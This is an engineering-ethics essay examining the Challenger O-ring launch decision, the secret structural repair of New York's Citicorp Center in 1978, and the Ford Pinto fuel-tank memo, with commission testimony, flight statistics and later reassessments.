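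On a preliminary call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. He suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program from Houston. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked some thirty people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* quotes the participants' accounts of it. Boisjoly and Thompson argued that cold would slow the primary O-ring until the secondary could no longer back it up. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which they had flown.

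NASA's managers objected on several grounds. They argued that temperature could not be the whole explanation, because blow-by had also occurred on an October 1985 flight with O-rings at 75°F. Small-scale tests with cold gas at 30°F had found no problem. Mulloy added that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Ebeling remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words but said they had been taken out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

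Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the boosters, at first supported his engineers, then asked for five minutes to confer in private. The Thiokol group in Utah muted its line, and the break lasted half an hour.

Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, opened the discussion by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint for the executives again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the black soot from the January 1985 flight. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the executives. Only the four executives took part in the final decision. Three favored launching, but Lund hesitated. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted to launch.

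Kilminster came back on the line at about 11 p.m. and read out the reasons for launching. He said the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and the secondary O-ring was in position if the primary failed. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

McDonald had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida during the break. He understood that the motor was qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that those figures referred to the average temperature of the fuel. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel would barely cool in hours of extreme cold, however cold the O-rings got. He also suggested waiting until the afternoon, when the forecast was for 48°F to 50°F. NASA had already rejected that because of conditions at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

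When Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, McDonald refused to sign it, and Kilminster signed instead. Newspapers later reported that McDonald's supervisor had overruled him, but McDonald testified that he had chosen not to sign (Rogers Commission, *Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986). After the call, he told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch because of the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the storm that was driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain it to a board of inquiry. They answered that these matters were not his concern, but that they would pass them on.

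Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich and told him about the recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but not about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy maintained that they had settled the issue at their own level and had no reason to report it higher. At 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches, and he told nobody else.

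Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., with its O-rings at an estimated 31°F. Within a second, black smoke puffed from a joint in the right booster. Rogers later asked four senior officials, including Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. All four said no, and Thomas added that he would not have launched had he known.

### Who had to prove what

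At many earlier NASA reviews, McDonald had to justify every minor defect in Thiokol's hardware before Marshall would accept it. He testified that January 27 was different: "I didn't have to prove that I was ready to fly." Thiokol had to prove that it was not ready. The burden of proof decided the outcome because neither side could prove its case. Lund told the commission that he and his colleagues had tried to show that the motor would fail and could not. He noticed only days later that the roles had switched.

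Mulloy did not think he had reversed the burden of proof. He testified that he always probed a contractor's reasoning to check that it was sound. In his view, the weather broke none of NASA's approved launch rules, and Thiokol was asking for a new rule, so Thiokol had to justify it. McDonald started from what engineers had tested. No shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F, so the people who wanted to go 20 degrees lower had to show that it was safe. McDonald's argument was stronger. The launch rules may have omitted joint temperature only because nobody had thought about it, so the omission was no evidence that the joint worked in the cold.

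The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, and said that engineers probably reacted to them more strongly than managers did.

### What the flight record showed

The participants that evening compared only flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at O-ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no obvious pattern. The commission added the flights without damage, all of which had been at 66°F or above.

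The table below comes from the commission's flight-by-flight data. It leaves out one warm flight, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.

| Flights before Challenger | O-rings at 53–63°F | O-rings at 66–81°F |
|---|---|---|
| Damage in a field joint | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Damage in a field joint, counting only flights after the stronger leak check began | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
| Damage in a field joint or a nozzle joint | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

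If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights out of 23 would include all four of the coldest is about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing 65°F as the cutoff between cold and warm has already seen the results. A more serious complication is that all four cold flights came after Thiokol raised the pressure of the leak check, so the check could have caused the damage instead of the cold. The second row suggests that it did not, because cold flights were still damaged more often than warm flights with the same check. The pattern was easy to miss because nozzle joints were often damaged in warm weather too (third row), so anyone who combined the two kinds of joint would have seen a much weaker effect.

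Three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, went further in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage in one field joint and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their basic model was

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *T*

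This gives each joint about a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F and an 82 percent chance at 31°F, at which about five of a shuttle's six joints would be expected to be damaged.

Damage to an O-ring leads to disaster only if gas gets past both O-rings in the joint. Allowing for this, Dalal and his colleagues estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F. Both estimates are rough, and the first requires extrapolating 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, but all the data existed before the launch.

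The estimate also shows how much depended on the burden of proof. If the risk was 13 percent, a launch in that cold would succeed about seven times in eight, so no honest analysis could have used that figure to prove either that Challenger would fail or that it was safe to fly.

### Did the engineers argue badly?

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, argued that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to show the evidence for it. Their charts put temperatures and damage on different pages and left out the flights without damage. Tufte plotted a damage score against temperature for every earlier flight and marked Challenger's forecast temperature, which was far colder than any of them. He believed that nobody who saw this graph would have launched.

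Boisjoly replied in 2002 in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, which he wrote with the philosopher Wade Robison and two others. They argued that the engineers did not have, that evening, the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights, so they could not have drawn Tufte's graph. They also accused Tufte of mixing O-ring temperatures from past flights with the air temperature forecast for Challenger, and of scoring the wrong kind of damage. His score combined erosion with blow-by, but Boisjoly was worried about blow-by, because it meant that the primary O-ring had failed to seal in time.

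Tufte was right about which evidence was missing. The damage on the 75°F flight was the NASA managers' best argument, and a list of the undamaged warm flights would have weakened it. But the engineers were not necessarily to blame. They had an afternoon to prepare, and Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data on how cold affected the rubber. The commission faulted both Thiokol and NASA for never analyzing the flight record by temperature, though they had had a year to do so since the January 1985 flight.

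A graph might not have been enough, either. Russell still thinks the engineers faced an impossible demand. In *40 years after Challenger* (Michigan Public, 2026), a report by radio journalist Howard Berkes, Russell says they could show that the risk was rising, but "you just can't" prove that the O-rings will fail.

### Going public after the accident

No one took the warning outside normal channels before the launch. Thiokol's teleconference with NASA was a normal channel, because contractors routinely report problems to their customers. None of the engineers tried to reach Aldrich, the crew, a member of Congress or a newspaper.

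McDonald's reason was that he was "absolutely positive", as he told the commission, that Mulloy and Reinartz had passed on his concerns, because that was how the system worked. Boisjoly's reason was partly one of principle. He testified that he had had his say, and that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide. There was also little time, since Kilminster's fax arrived at about 11:45 p.m., less than twelve hours before liftoff.

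In their testimony after the accident, NASA's witnesses left out the dispute. At the first public hearing, on February 6, Lovingood said there had been some concern about the cold and that Thiokol had recommended launching. Four days later, Mulloy gave a similar account in a closed session. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F. The excerpts the Rogers Commission read into the record on February 14 show that he was careful. When Rogers asked whether the company had ever changed its mind, McDonald said it had, and that much of the data really was inconclusive.

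Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to talk about the accident, but on February 19 Boisjoly and Ebeling separately described the teleconference to reporters from National Public Radio (NPR). The public first heard the story the next morning, when NPR broadcast their accounts without naming them. McDonald and Boisjoly testified in public on February 25. These disclosures were whistleblowing because they revealed the employer's failings outside its chain of command, but they came too late to prevent the accident. The philosopher Michael Davis later used Boisjoly's testimony to argue that preventing harm is not what makes whistleblowing a duty.

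### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

Thiokol demoted and sidelined McDonald. Members of Congress, who controlled the company's main source of income, then promised that it would never get another NASA contract if it punished him or the other engineers for speaking out. Few whistleblowers have had protectors with that kind of power over their employer. Thiokol relented and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joints, work he later called "the best therapy in the world".

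Boisjoly did less well. He said that Thiokol had removed him from the accident investigation, threatened his job and tried to discredit him. He took medical retirement with post-traumatic stress and depression. On the first anniversary of the accident he filed two lawsuits, which sought a total of $3 billion according to the Deseret News article *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol*. He brought one for himself, on grounds that included defamation and the deliberate infliction of emotional distress, and the other in the government's name, to recover public money that he said Thiokol had obtained by fraud.

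Federal judge David Winder dismissed both in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988). He found it "ridiculous" to suggest that Thiokol had recommended the launch in order to hurt Boisjoly. Threatening an employee's job and discrediting him was "certainly not desirable behavior", Winder wrote, but it was not outrageous enough to justify damages under Utah law. He ruled on whether Boisjoly had a legal claim, and did not decide whether Thiokol had done these things. A company spokesman said the decision "vindicates us completely".

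Boisjoly said the rocket industry had blacklisted him. He became an independent forensic engineer, investigating failed products, and gave more than 550 lectures, many of them on ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

Two of the engineers who opposed the launch judged themselves very differently. Boisjoly, who died in 2012, told Berkes in 1987 that he had no regrets, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. Ebeling thought for thirty years that he should have done more. When he said so on the radio in 2016, hundreds of listeners and two of the people who had not heeded his warning wrote to comfort him before he died a few weeks later.

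Russell was in the room when Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching, and he particularly regrets not telling NASA then that the engineers still disagreed. Lucas and Hardy both testified that they would have opposed the launch had they known how strongly the engineers disagreed. Since April 2025 Russell has been describing his silence to launch managers at NASA's centers.

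## Citicorp Center: a structural flaw repaired in secret in 1978

In the summer of 1978, William LeMessurier, one of the best-known structural engineers in the United States, concluded that Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper he had designed, could blow down. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, he did not have to persuade managers who could overrule him. He told the owner and the city within days. Crews repaired the tower at night, and the public was told there was no danger.

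Most of what students learn about the case comes from *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), a New Yorker article that relies heavily on LeMessurier's recollections. Former colleagues have since disputed parts of his story, and engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, have questioned whether the winds he feared were the dangerous ones.

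### A tower on four legs

Citicorp, a bank, wanted to build a tower on a Manhattan block whose northwest corner belonged to St. Peter's Lutheran Church. The church agreed to sell if Citicorp built it a new church on the same corner, separate from the tower. LeMessurier and the architect, Hugh Stubbins, therefore raised the 59-story tower on four 114-foot columns, one under the middle of each side. The tower's corners extend 72 feet beyond the columns, over the church and a plaza.

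LeMessurier used chevron braces, pairs of steel diagonals that form a V on each face, to carry the load at the corners sideways to the columns. The braces were arranged in six tiers, each eight stories high with eight diagonals. The design needed 25,000 tons of steel, compared with 60,000 for the Empire State Building, but a light building sways more in the wind. To reduce the sway, LeMessurier installed a tuned mass damper, a concrete block of about 400 tons that floated on a film of oil near the roof and moved against the motion of the building. He intended the damper to keep occupants comfortable, and it needed electricity to work.

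LeMessurier's design specified welded joints in the diagonals. *LeMessurier Stands Tall*, a case study for architects (Vardaro, 2016), reports that Bethlehem Steel, which built the frame, proposed bolts instead and offered Citicorp a credit of $250,000. LeMessurier's New York office accepted in August 1974. Bolted joints were cheaper and normally safe if there were enough bolts.

### Why LeMessurier feared quartering winds

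New York's building code required engineers to check a tower only against winds that struck a face squarely. In June 1978, after a call from a student, LeMessurier calculated the effect of a quartering wind, which strikes a corner and pushes on two faces at once. In four of the eight diagonals in each tier the two pushes almost canceled out, but in the other four the strain rose by 40 percent. This matches simple geometry, since a wind at 45 degrees pushes along each of the building's two axes with about 0.71 of its force, and where both effects add, the total is 1.41.

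The steel could take 40 percent more force, but the bolts might not. Wind pulls some of the joints apart while the building's weight presses them together, so the bolts carry only the difference. Suppose a face wind pulls on a joint with 100 units of force and the weight presses it together with 75, leaving the bolts to carry 25. A quartering wind raises the pull to 140 while the weight still supplies 75, so the bolts must carry 65. That is an increase of 160 percent, the figure LeMessurier reached for the real joints.

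By his own account, he had learned of the change to bolts only that May. On July 24 he went to his New York office and found that his team had designed the bolts for face winds alone. The team had also wrongly classified the diagonals as trusses rather than columns. The steel industry's specification for column joints let engineers count only three-quarters of the building's weight, which left a margin of safety, but trusses were exempt, so the team counted all of it. In the example above, the specification would have required bolts for about 44 units, and the team would have provided for 25. Vardaro writes that the real joints had half the bolts they needed.

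Two days later LeMessurier flew to Canada to see Alan Davenport, a leading wind expert who had tested models of the tower during its design. Davenport's group told him that in a real storm the building would vibrate, which could push the increase above 40 percent. LeMessurier took their figures to his summer house on an island in Maine and checked the tower joint by joint. The weakest joint was on the thirtieth floor, and if it failed, the whole building would fall.

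He then used weather records to estimate how often a strong enough storm would occur. The ten-year figures in the table follow from his estimates, assuming each year's weather is independent of the last.

| Condition of the tower | Average interval between storms that would destroy it | Chance of such a storm within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| As built, damper not working | 16 years | 48% |
| As built, damper working | 55 years | 17% |
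| After the repair, damper not working | 700 years | 1.4% |

The first row mattered most to LeMessurier because a severe storm could easily cut off the damper's power. Some later accounts say that a 70-mile-an-hour wind would have toppled the tower. He refused to give lawyers a single speed because a wind's effect also depended on its direction and duration.

### Whom he told, and how the repair went

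LeMessurier recalled considering three options. He could stay silent, since only Davenport knew the full implications and would not reveal them. He could kill himself. Or he could report the flaw and risk lawsuits, bankruptcy and disgrace. He said the clarity of the numbers left him no real choice.

On Monday, July 31, LeMessurier told Stubbins's lawyer about the flaw, and the lawyer advised him to speak to his insurers before telling Citicorp. The insurers warned him not to discuss it with anyone else. Their lawyers met him the next day and called in Leslie Robertson, a structural engineer who had worked on the World Trade Center. Robertson took the danger seriously and refused to count the damper as protection, because nobody had proved it worked as a safety device. On August 2, LeMessurier and Stubbins told John Reed, a Citicorp executive with an engineering background. The bank's chairman,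 Walter Wriston, came to LeMessurier's office the same day and backed the repair.

The plan was to weld steel plates, two inches thick and six feet long, over more than 200 bolted joints. Carpenters put up plywood enclosures in the early evening, welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. with the fire alarms switched off, and laborers cleaned up before the office staff arrived. LeMessurier constantly recalculated which joint to fix next. Citicorp installed emergency generators for the damper, and forecasters supplied wind predictions four times a day.

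Robertson also insisted on an evacuation plan, which LeMessurier had dreaded discussing. The Red Cross estimated that as many as 200,000 people could die if the tower fell. If forecasters warned of high winds, the police and the mayor's emergency office were to clear the building and the area around it, a ten-block radius according to Vardaro, and up to 2,000 Red Cross workers would provide food and shelter.

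On August 8 LeMessurier explained the whole problem, including his own office's part in it, to the acting building commissioner and nine other city officials. They praised his candor and arranged to certify more welders quickly.

On September 1, forecasters reported that Hurricane Ella was heading for New York. By then welders had fixed the most critical joints, and LeMessurier told the bank that the tower could survive a 200-year storm if the damper kept running. The hurricane turned out to sea within hours. On September 13, Robertson recommended ending the evacuation plans, and the welders finished in October.

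Citicorp put its costs at $4.3 million, according to LeMessurier, but accepted $2 million from his insurers without going to court. LeMessurier expected the insurers to raise his premium, but they lowered it after his secretary argued that he had prevented one of the worst insurance disasters ever.

### What the public heard

On the morning of August 8, before LeMessurier met the city officials, the bank announced that engineers had recommended some additional welding. It said the engineers "have assured us that there is no danger". A senior vice president told the Daily News that Citicorp was a cautious organization that wore "both belts and suspenders". The bank attributed the work to new wind data, an explanation LeMessurier had supplied after one of Davenport's assistants mentioned that winds might be slightly stronger than the original tests had assumed. The acting building commissioner,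 who knew the truth, repeated this explanation to reporters.

LeMessurier also misled his own profession. Kremer's *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case* (2002) quotes an August 1978 interview in which he told the trade magazine Engineering News-Record that the tower had well over the support it needed and that the new bracing merely supplemented it.

A New York Times reporter tried to reach LeMessurier on August 9. When he returned the call that evening, he heard a recording, because a strike had shut down the city's major newspapers. The story stayed hidden for almost seventeen years. Morgenstern heard about it at a dinner party, telephoned LeMessurier in 1991, and published an article in the New Yorker in May 1995.

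### Which student called?

Morgenstern described the caller as a young man from an engineering school in New Jersey whose professor thought the columns were in the wrong place. Later accounts identified the student as Diane Hartley, who wrote her 1978 Princeton thesis about the tower. She calculated that quartering winds produced higher stresses than face winds and raised this with Joel Weinstein, a junior engineer in LeMessurier's New York office. Weinstein assured her that the building was safe. She quoted his answer in her thesis, and her supervisor, David Billington, noticed that it contradicted her numbers. 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, a 2014 radio program, reports that Hartley learned of the repairs only when she saw a BBC documentary.

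LeMessurier described a long telephone conversation with a student, but Hartley never spoke to him. In *Citicorp Building*, Lee DeCarolis recalls calling LeMessurier in spring 1978 as a first-year architecture student at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, after his professor had criticized the position of the columns. He says LeMessurier broke off for a meeting and then called back, as in Morgenstern's article. DeCarolis recognized himself in a book in 2011.

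His account matches LeMessurier's closely, but he says he knew nothing about quartering winds, so he cannot have pointed out the flaw. Hartley did ask about them, but nobody has established how much of her question reached LeMessurier. When a coworker later asked LeMessurier whether the student might have been a woman, he replied that he didn't know because he had not spoken with the student, according to the Online Ethics Center's *William LeMessurier*. This contradicts what he had told Morgenstern. Most likely, two students contacted the firm independently and LeMessurier's memory merged them. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* (2025) also describes two students, according to a review by the American Society of Civil Engineers, *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025).

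### A responsible engineer's disclosure

LeMessurier headed the firm that had made the mistake, so when he told the client and the city, the firm was admitting its own error. Morgenstern wrote that LeMessurier had to "blow the whistle quickly on himself", but this was not whistleblowing in the usual sense, because he bypassed no chain of command. He risked his business and his reputation, but no employer could silence or fire him.

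Others involved in the repair could have blown the whistle by telling the tenants, a choice closer to the one Boisjoly faced at Thiokol. Engineers, contractors, lawyers and city officials knew that the bank's statement was false. Kremer points out that none of them came forward to correct it.

### Model conduct or deception

After 1995, teachers of engineering ethics quickly adopted LeMessurier as an example of how to behave. The Online Ethics Center's account praises him for acting "immediately, appropriately, and efficiently", and textbooks present him alongside Boisjoly. In a column after his death in 2007, Hoke called his behavior "praiseworthy and exemplary" but did not mention the secrecy.

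The praise is well founded, because LeMessurier could probably have kept quiet but reported a mistake that might have ruined him. He also brought a workable repair with his report. Robertson, who had clashed with him that summer, admired his openness and doubted that every engineer would have done the same.

Kremer accepts that the repair averted a disaster but objects to how the participants treated everyone else. Thousands of people worked, lived and shopped near the tower during hurricane season, and they would have learned of the danger only when a storm was close. At MIT in 1995, LeMessurier cheerfully defended misleading the public. "We had to cook up a line of bull," he said, and he called white lies at that point "entirely moral" because there was no need to terrify people.

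He had some reason to fear panic, and hurricanes usually give days of warning. But Robertson had worried about a tornado, which would not give that much warning. To avoid panic, the bank also did not have to say that there was no danger. Tenants who believed that statement had no reason to stay home on a windy day.

In *Duty To Report Unsafe Conditions/Client Request For Secrecy* (Case 98-9), the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical case closely modeled on Citicorp. The board called the engineer's prompt report to his client "commendable" but found that he and the city engineer both acted unethically by keeping the problem secret. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim but said this did not justify leaving thousands of people at risk for months with only an untested evacuation plan. It concluded that the engineer should have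 told his client that he would go to the authorities unless the client promptly made a plan to protect and inform the public.

This is stricter than the standard Schwartz described, which asks only that engineers report to the right authority. LeMessurier had told ten city officials everything, so by Schwartz's standard he could leave the decision about the public to them. But he could not use that defense for the cover story, because he had helped to write it.

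Kremer also complains that LeMessurier withheld a valuable lesson from other engineers. In April 1995, after Morgenstern had written his article, LeMessurier presented a paper on wind engineering that discussed the Citicorp tower at length but left out the crisis. He also told his MIT audience that he knew of another tower, about fifty stories tall, that was "totally under-designed", but he would not name it.

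ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, a review of Greenburg's book, compares the unexamined switch to bolts with the 1981 collapse of walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where a changed steel drawing also did not get a thorough engineering review. An honest account of Citicorp in 1978 might not have prevented the collapse, but it would have warned engineers about the same kind of failure.

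Colleagues also dispute how much LeMessurier knew. Robert McNamara, who managed the Citicorp project in LeMessurier's Cambridge office, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied quartering winds early on and decided that they did not govern the design. He also said the two had discussed the change to bolts, and that the Cambridge office had approved it in principle. Greenburg found the firm's confidential report on the crisis, "Project SERENE", among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard, and interviewed several people who questioned LeMessurier's judgment. ENR's reviewer concludes that Greenburg's book takes away some, but not all, of the credit for LeMessurier's confession. Like LeMessurier, McNamara and the others had reputations to protect.

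### Did the tower need the repair?

In 2019 a NIST team that included Dat Duthinh, a former student of Billington's, used modern methods to compare corner winds with face winds. The team chose a famous building to draw attention to its technique. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) used wind-tunnel data from Tokyo Polytechnic University, which had measured the pressure at 500 points on a model of a square tower, 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. The team applied these pressures to a computer model of a frame like Citicorp's, with a wind of about 100 miles an hour at the roof, and calculated the forces in its members from moment to moment.

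The table gives the highest load the study found in each member as a fraction of what the member can bear. A value of 1 means the member has reached its limit.

| Member | Face wind | Corner wind |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal brace, first tier | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Diagonal brace, third tier | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Diagonal brace, fifth tier | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Leg | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Corner winds loaded the braces and legs about 20 to 30 percent less than face winds did. One reason is that wind on a flat face sheds swirls of air that shake the tower from side to side, and this sideways force was much weaker in corner winds. *Blown Away*, a short NIST account by Duthinh, concludes that a tower safely designed for face winds would also have withstood corner winds and would not have needed strengthening.

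Duthinh then obtained results from the original wind-tunnel tests and, in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads* (2020), suggested that LeMessurier's error was to treat a corner wind as two steady face winds whose effects peaked at the same moment. If each is as strong as an ordinary face wind, the stress in some diagonals doubles, as in a sketch that LeMessurier showed at MIT. Real gusts on two faces do not peak together, but computers in 1978 could not calculate the force in every member from moment to moment, so engineers had to combine the loads by simpler rules.

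Duthinh adds that when loads act on both axes at once, the current American standard sets each at 75 percent of its value when acting alone. Together they add up to 150 percent of one full load in any diagonal where their effects combine fully, so an engineer who used only that rule today would still have reason to check the corner winds.

The 2019 study has important limits. It modeled a tower in open country, without the buildings around Citicorp. The team lacked the original wind-tunnel data and a complete set of blueprints, so it chose its own steel member sizes and adjusted them until the frame passed. Duthinh later noted that the original tests had included the surrounding buildings and also showed face winds to be worse overall, which partly answers the first objection.

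The study did not test Bethlehem's bolts, though. NIST's conclusion applies only if the tower was safe in face winds, and the design team's decision to count the building's full weight had weakened the joints against winds from every direction. LeMessurier may therefore have been right that the joints needed strengthening, even if he was wrong about corner winds. Duthinh calls corner winds the major reason for the repair but not the only one. He also finds it surprising that LeMessurier went ahead with the repair after consulting Davenport, who had developed methods for handling randomly varying wind.

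If McNamara's account is true, LeMessurier's first judgment of quartering winds, in the early 1970s, was closer to NIST's than his alarmed judgment in 1978. Engineers could settle much of this by redoing the tower's calculations with its actual joints and the original wind data, and the Project SERENE file may help them. LeMessurier didn't have NIST's methods and couldn't wait for them, and the best wind expert he could find had confirmed his fears. He was right to report the danger even if the repair proves to have been unnecessary. That possibility also matters for warnings about risks nobody can yet measure.

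## The Ford Pinto memo: what it said and who inside Ford spoke up

The story of the Pinto, a small car that Ford sold from 1970 to 1980, relies on one document. In the popular version, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than an $11 repair, so it kept selling a car that it knew would catch fire. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), by the journalist Mark Dowie, made this accusation famous.

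Ford's analysts wrote the memo in 1973, when the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, and it concerned a different kind of accident. Ford's crash tests and a little-known 1971 report are better evidence against the company.

### A fuel tank behind the axle

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968. Lee Iacocca, then a vice president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford was in a hurry, so its stylists settled the car's shape before the engineers had done their usual studies. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the ruling in the best-known Pinto lawsuit, describes the consequences. The judges were reviewing a verdict for the victims, so they had to resolve conflicts in the evidence in the victims' favor.

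The Pinto's fuel tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper, with only 9 or 10 inches of "crush space" to absorb a blow. The bumper was little more than a chrome strip, and the rear of the body lacked the reinforcing beams that Ford used in its overseas cars. The differential housing, the metal case around the gears in the middle of the axle, sat just ahead of the tank and had an exposed flange and a row of bolt heads. A hard blow from behind could push the tank onto the bolts and puncture it. It could also tear off the filler neck and open gaps between the wheel wells and the floor that let fuel spray into the cabin.

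American manufacturers usually put the fuel tank behind the axle in small cars, while European and Japanese manufacturers preferred it above. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, re-examined the record in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics paper, summarizes many of his findings, including that Ford apparently intended to put the tank above the axle until it saw how awkward that would be in a hatchback. Another finding concerns the bumper, which the judges called the flimsiest on any American car. At a later criminal trial, an expert for the prosecution conceded that it was about the same as those on three competing small cars, and added, "I would say they were all bad."

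### What the crash tests showed

Ford tested the Pinto's fuel system against two kinds of barrier. In a fixed-barrier test, the car runs backward into a wall, and all the energy of its motion goes into crushing it. In a moving-barrier test, a heavy rolling barrier hits the parked car and pushes it forward, so some of the energy goes into moving the car instead. If the barrier weighs twice as much as the car, the car absorbs only about two-thirds as much energy as in a fixed-barrier test at the same speed.

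The Pinto failed both moving-barrier and fixed-barrier tests. When a moving barrier hit early prototypes at 21 miles an hour, their tanks slid forward, ruptured and leaked. A production Pinto that hit a fixed barrier at 21 miles an hour lost its filler neck, and a bolt head pierced the tank. Ford also found changes that worked in fixed-barrier tests. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak at 21 miles an hour, a Pinto with two added beams passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31.

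No federal rule covered rear impacts when the Pinto went on sale. In January 1969 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, had proposed a moving-barrier test at 20 miles an hour, which Ford publicly supported. In August 1970, as Pinto production began, NHTSA proposed replacing it with a harsher fixed-barrier test, to be followed by one at 30 miles an hour. Ford objected to the stricter proposal but decided to meet the original one voluntarily by 1973. Ford was therefore breaking no law, although an internal report in September 1970 identified the Pinto as the model with the "most difficulty in achieving compliance".

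Other small cars leaked too. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove a full-size Plymouth into a parked Chevrolet Vega, one of the Pinto's main competitors, at 39.8 miles an hour. One of the Vega's own shock-absorber brackets ruptured its tank. In a second test, a Datsun hit a Pinto at 38.5 miles an hour. The differential housing tore a corner of the Pinto's tank, which lost more than a quart of fuel a minute. According to the textbook *Engineering Ethics* (2006), the proposed federal limit was one ounce a minute, in a barrier test at 30 miles an hour. The Vega was hit harder than the Pinto because the Plymouth was much heavier than the Datsun. The Vega also passed rear-impact tests that the Pinto failed.

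The victims' lawyers in the Grimshaw case listed what better protection would have cost. A shield between the tank and the differential housing would have cost $2.35 per car. A stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space would have cost $15.30 in total. The evidence suggested that these four changes together would have kept the tank safe when a large sedan hit the Pinto at 34 to 38 miles an hour.

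### The memo, line by line

In 1973 two Ford employees, Ernest Grush and Carol Saunby, wrote "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a measure with the money value placed on the harm it would prevent. Ford intended it for NHTSA, which wanted to limit how much fuel a car could leak when it rolled over. Mother Jones (1977) reprinted the calculation, and the table below shows the steps.

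| Item | Number per year | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| Modified cars | 11 million | $11 | $121.00 million |
| Modified light trucks | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.50 million |
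| **All costs** | | | **$137.50 million** |

Grush and Saunby rounded the benefits to $49.5 million and the costs to $137 million. Costs were nearly three times benefits, so by this method the rule was not worth adopting. The result depended heavily on the $11 estimate. The benefits came to just under $4 per vehicle, so the rule would have been worth adopting if the modification had cost less than that. With the other figures unchanged, it would also have been worth adopting if Grush and Saunby had valued each life at about $690,000.

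The Pinto memo took its value for a human life from the regulator, NHTSA, which in 1972 had estimated that each road death cost society $200,725. Most of that was lost productivity, and $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. People often find these numbers the most shocking part of the memo. An economist could fairly object that lost earnings are a poor measure of what a life is worth, but that objection applies to NHTSA as much as to Ford.

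### What the legend gets wrong

The memo dealt with rollovers, but the Pinto's notorious fires followed rear-end collisions. The memo's 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. Some retellings say they were all Pintos, though Ford built only about 3.15 million Pintos in ten years. Mother Jones could at least have noticed that the memo was about rollovers, because the table it reprinted mentions the "Static Rollover Test" in its heading.

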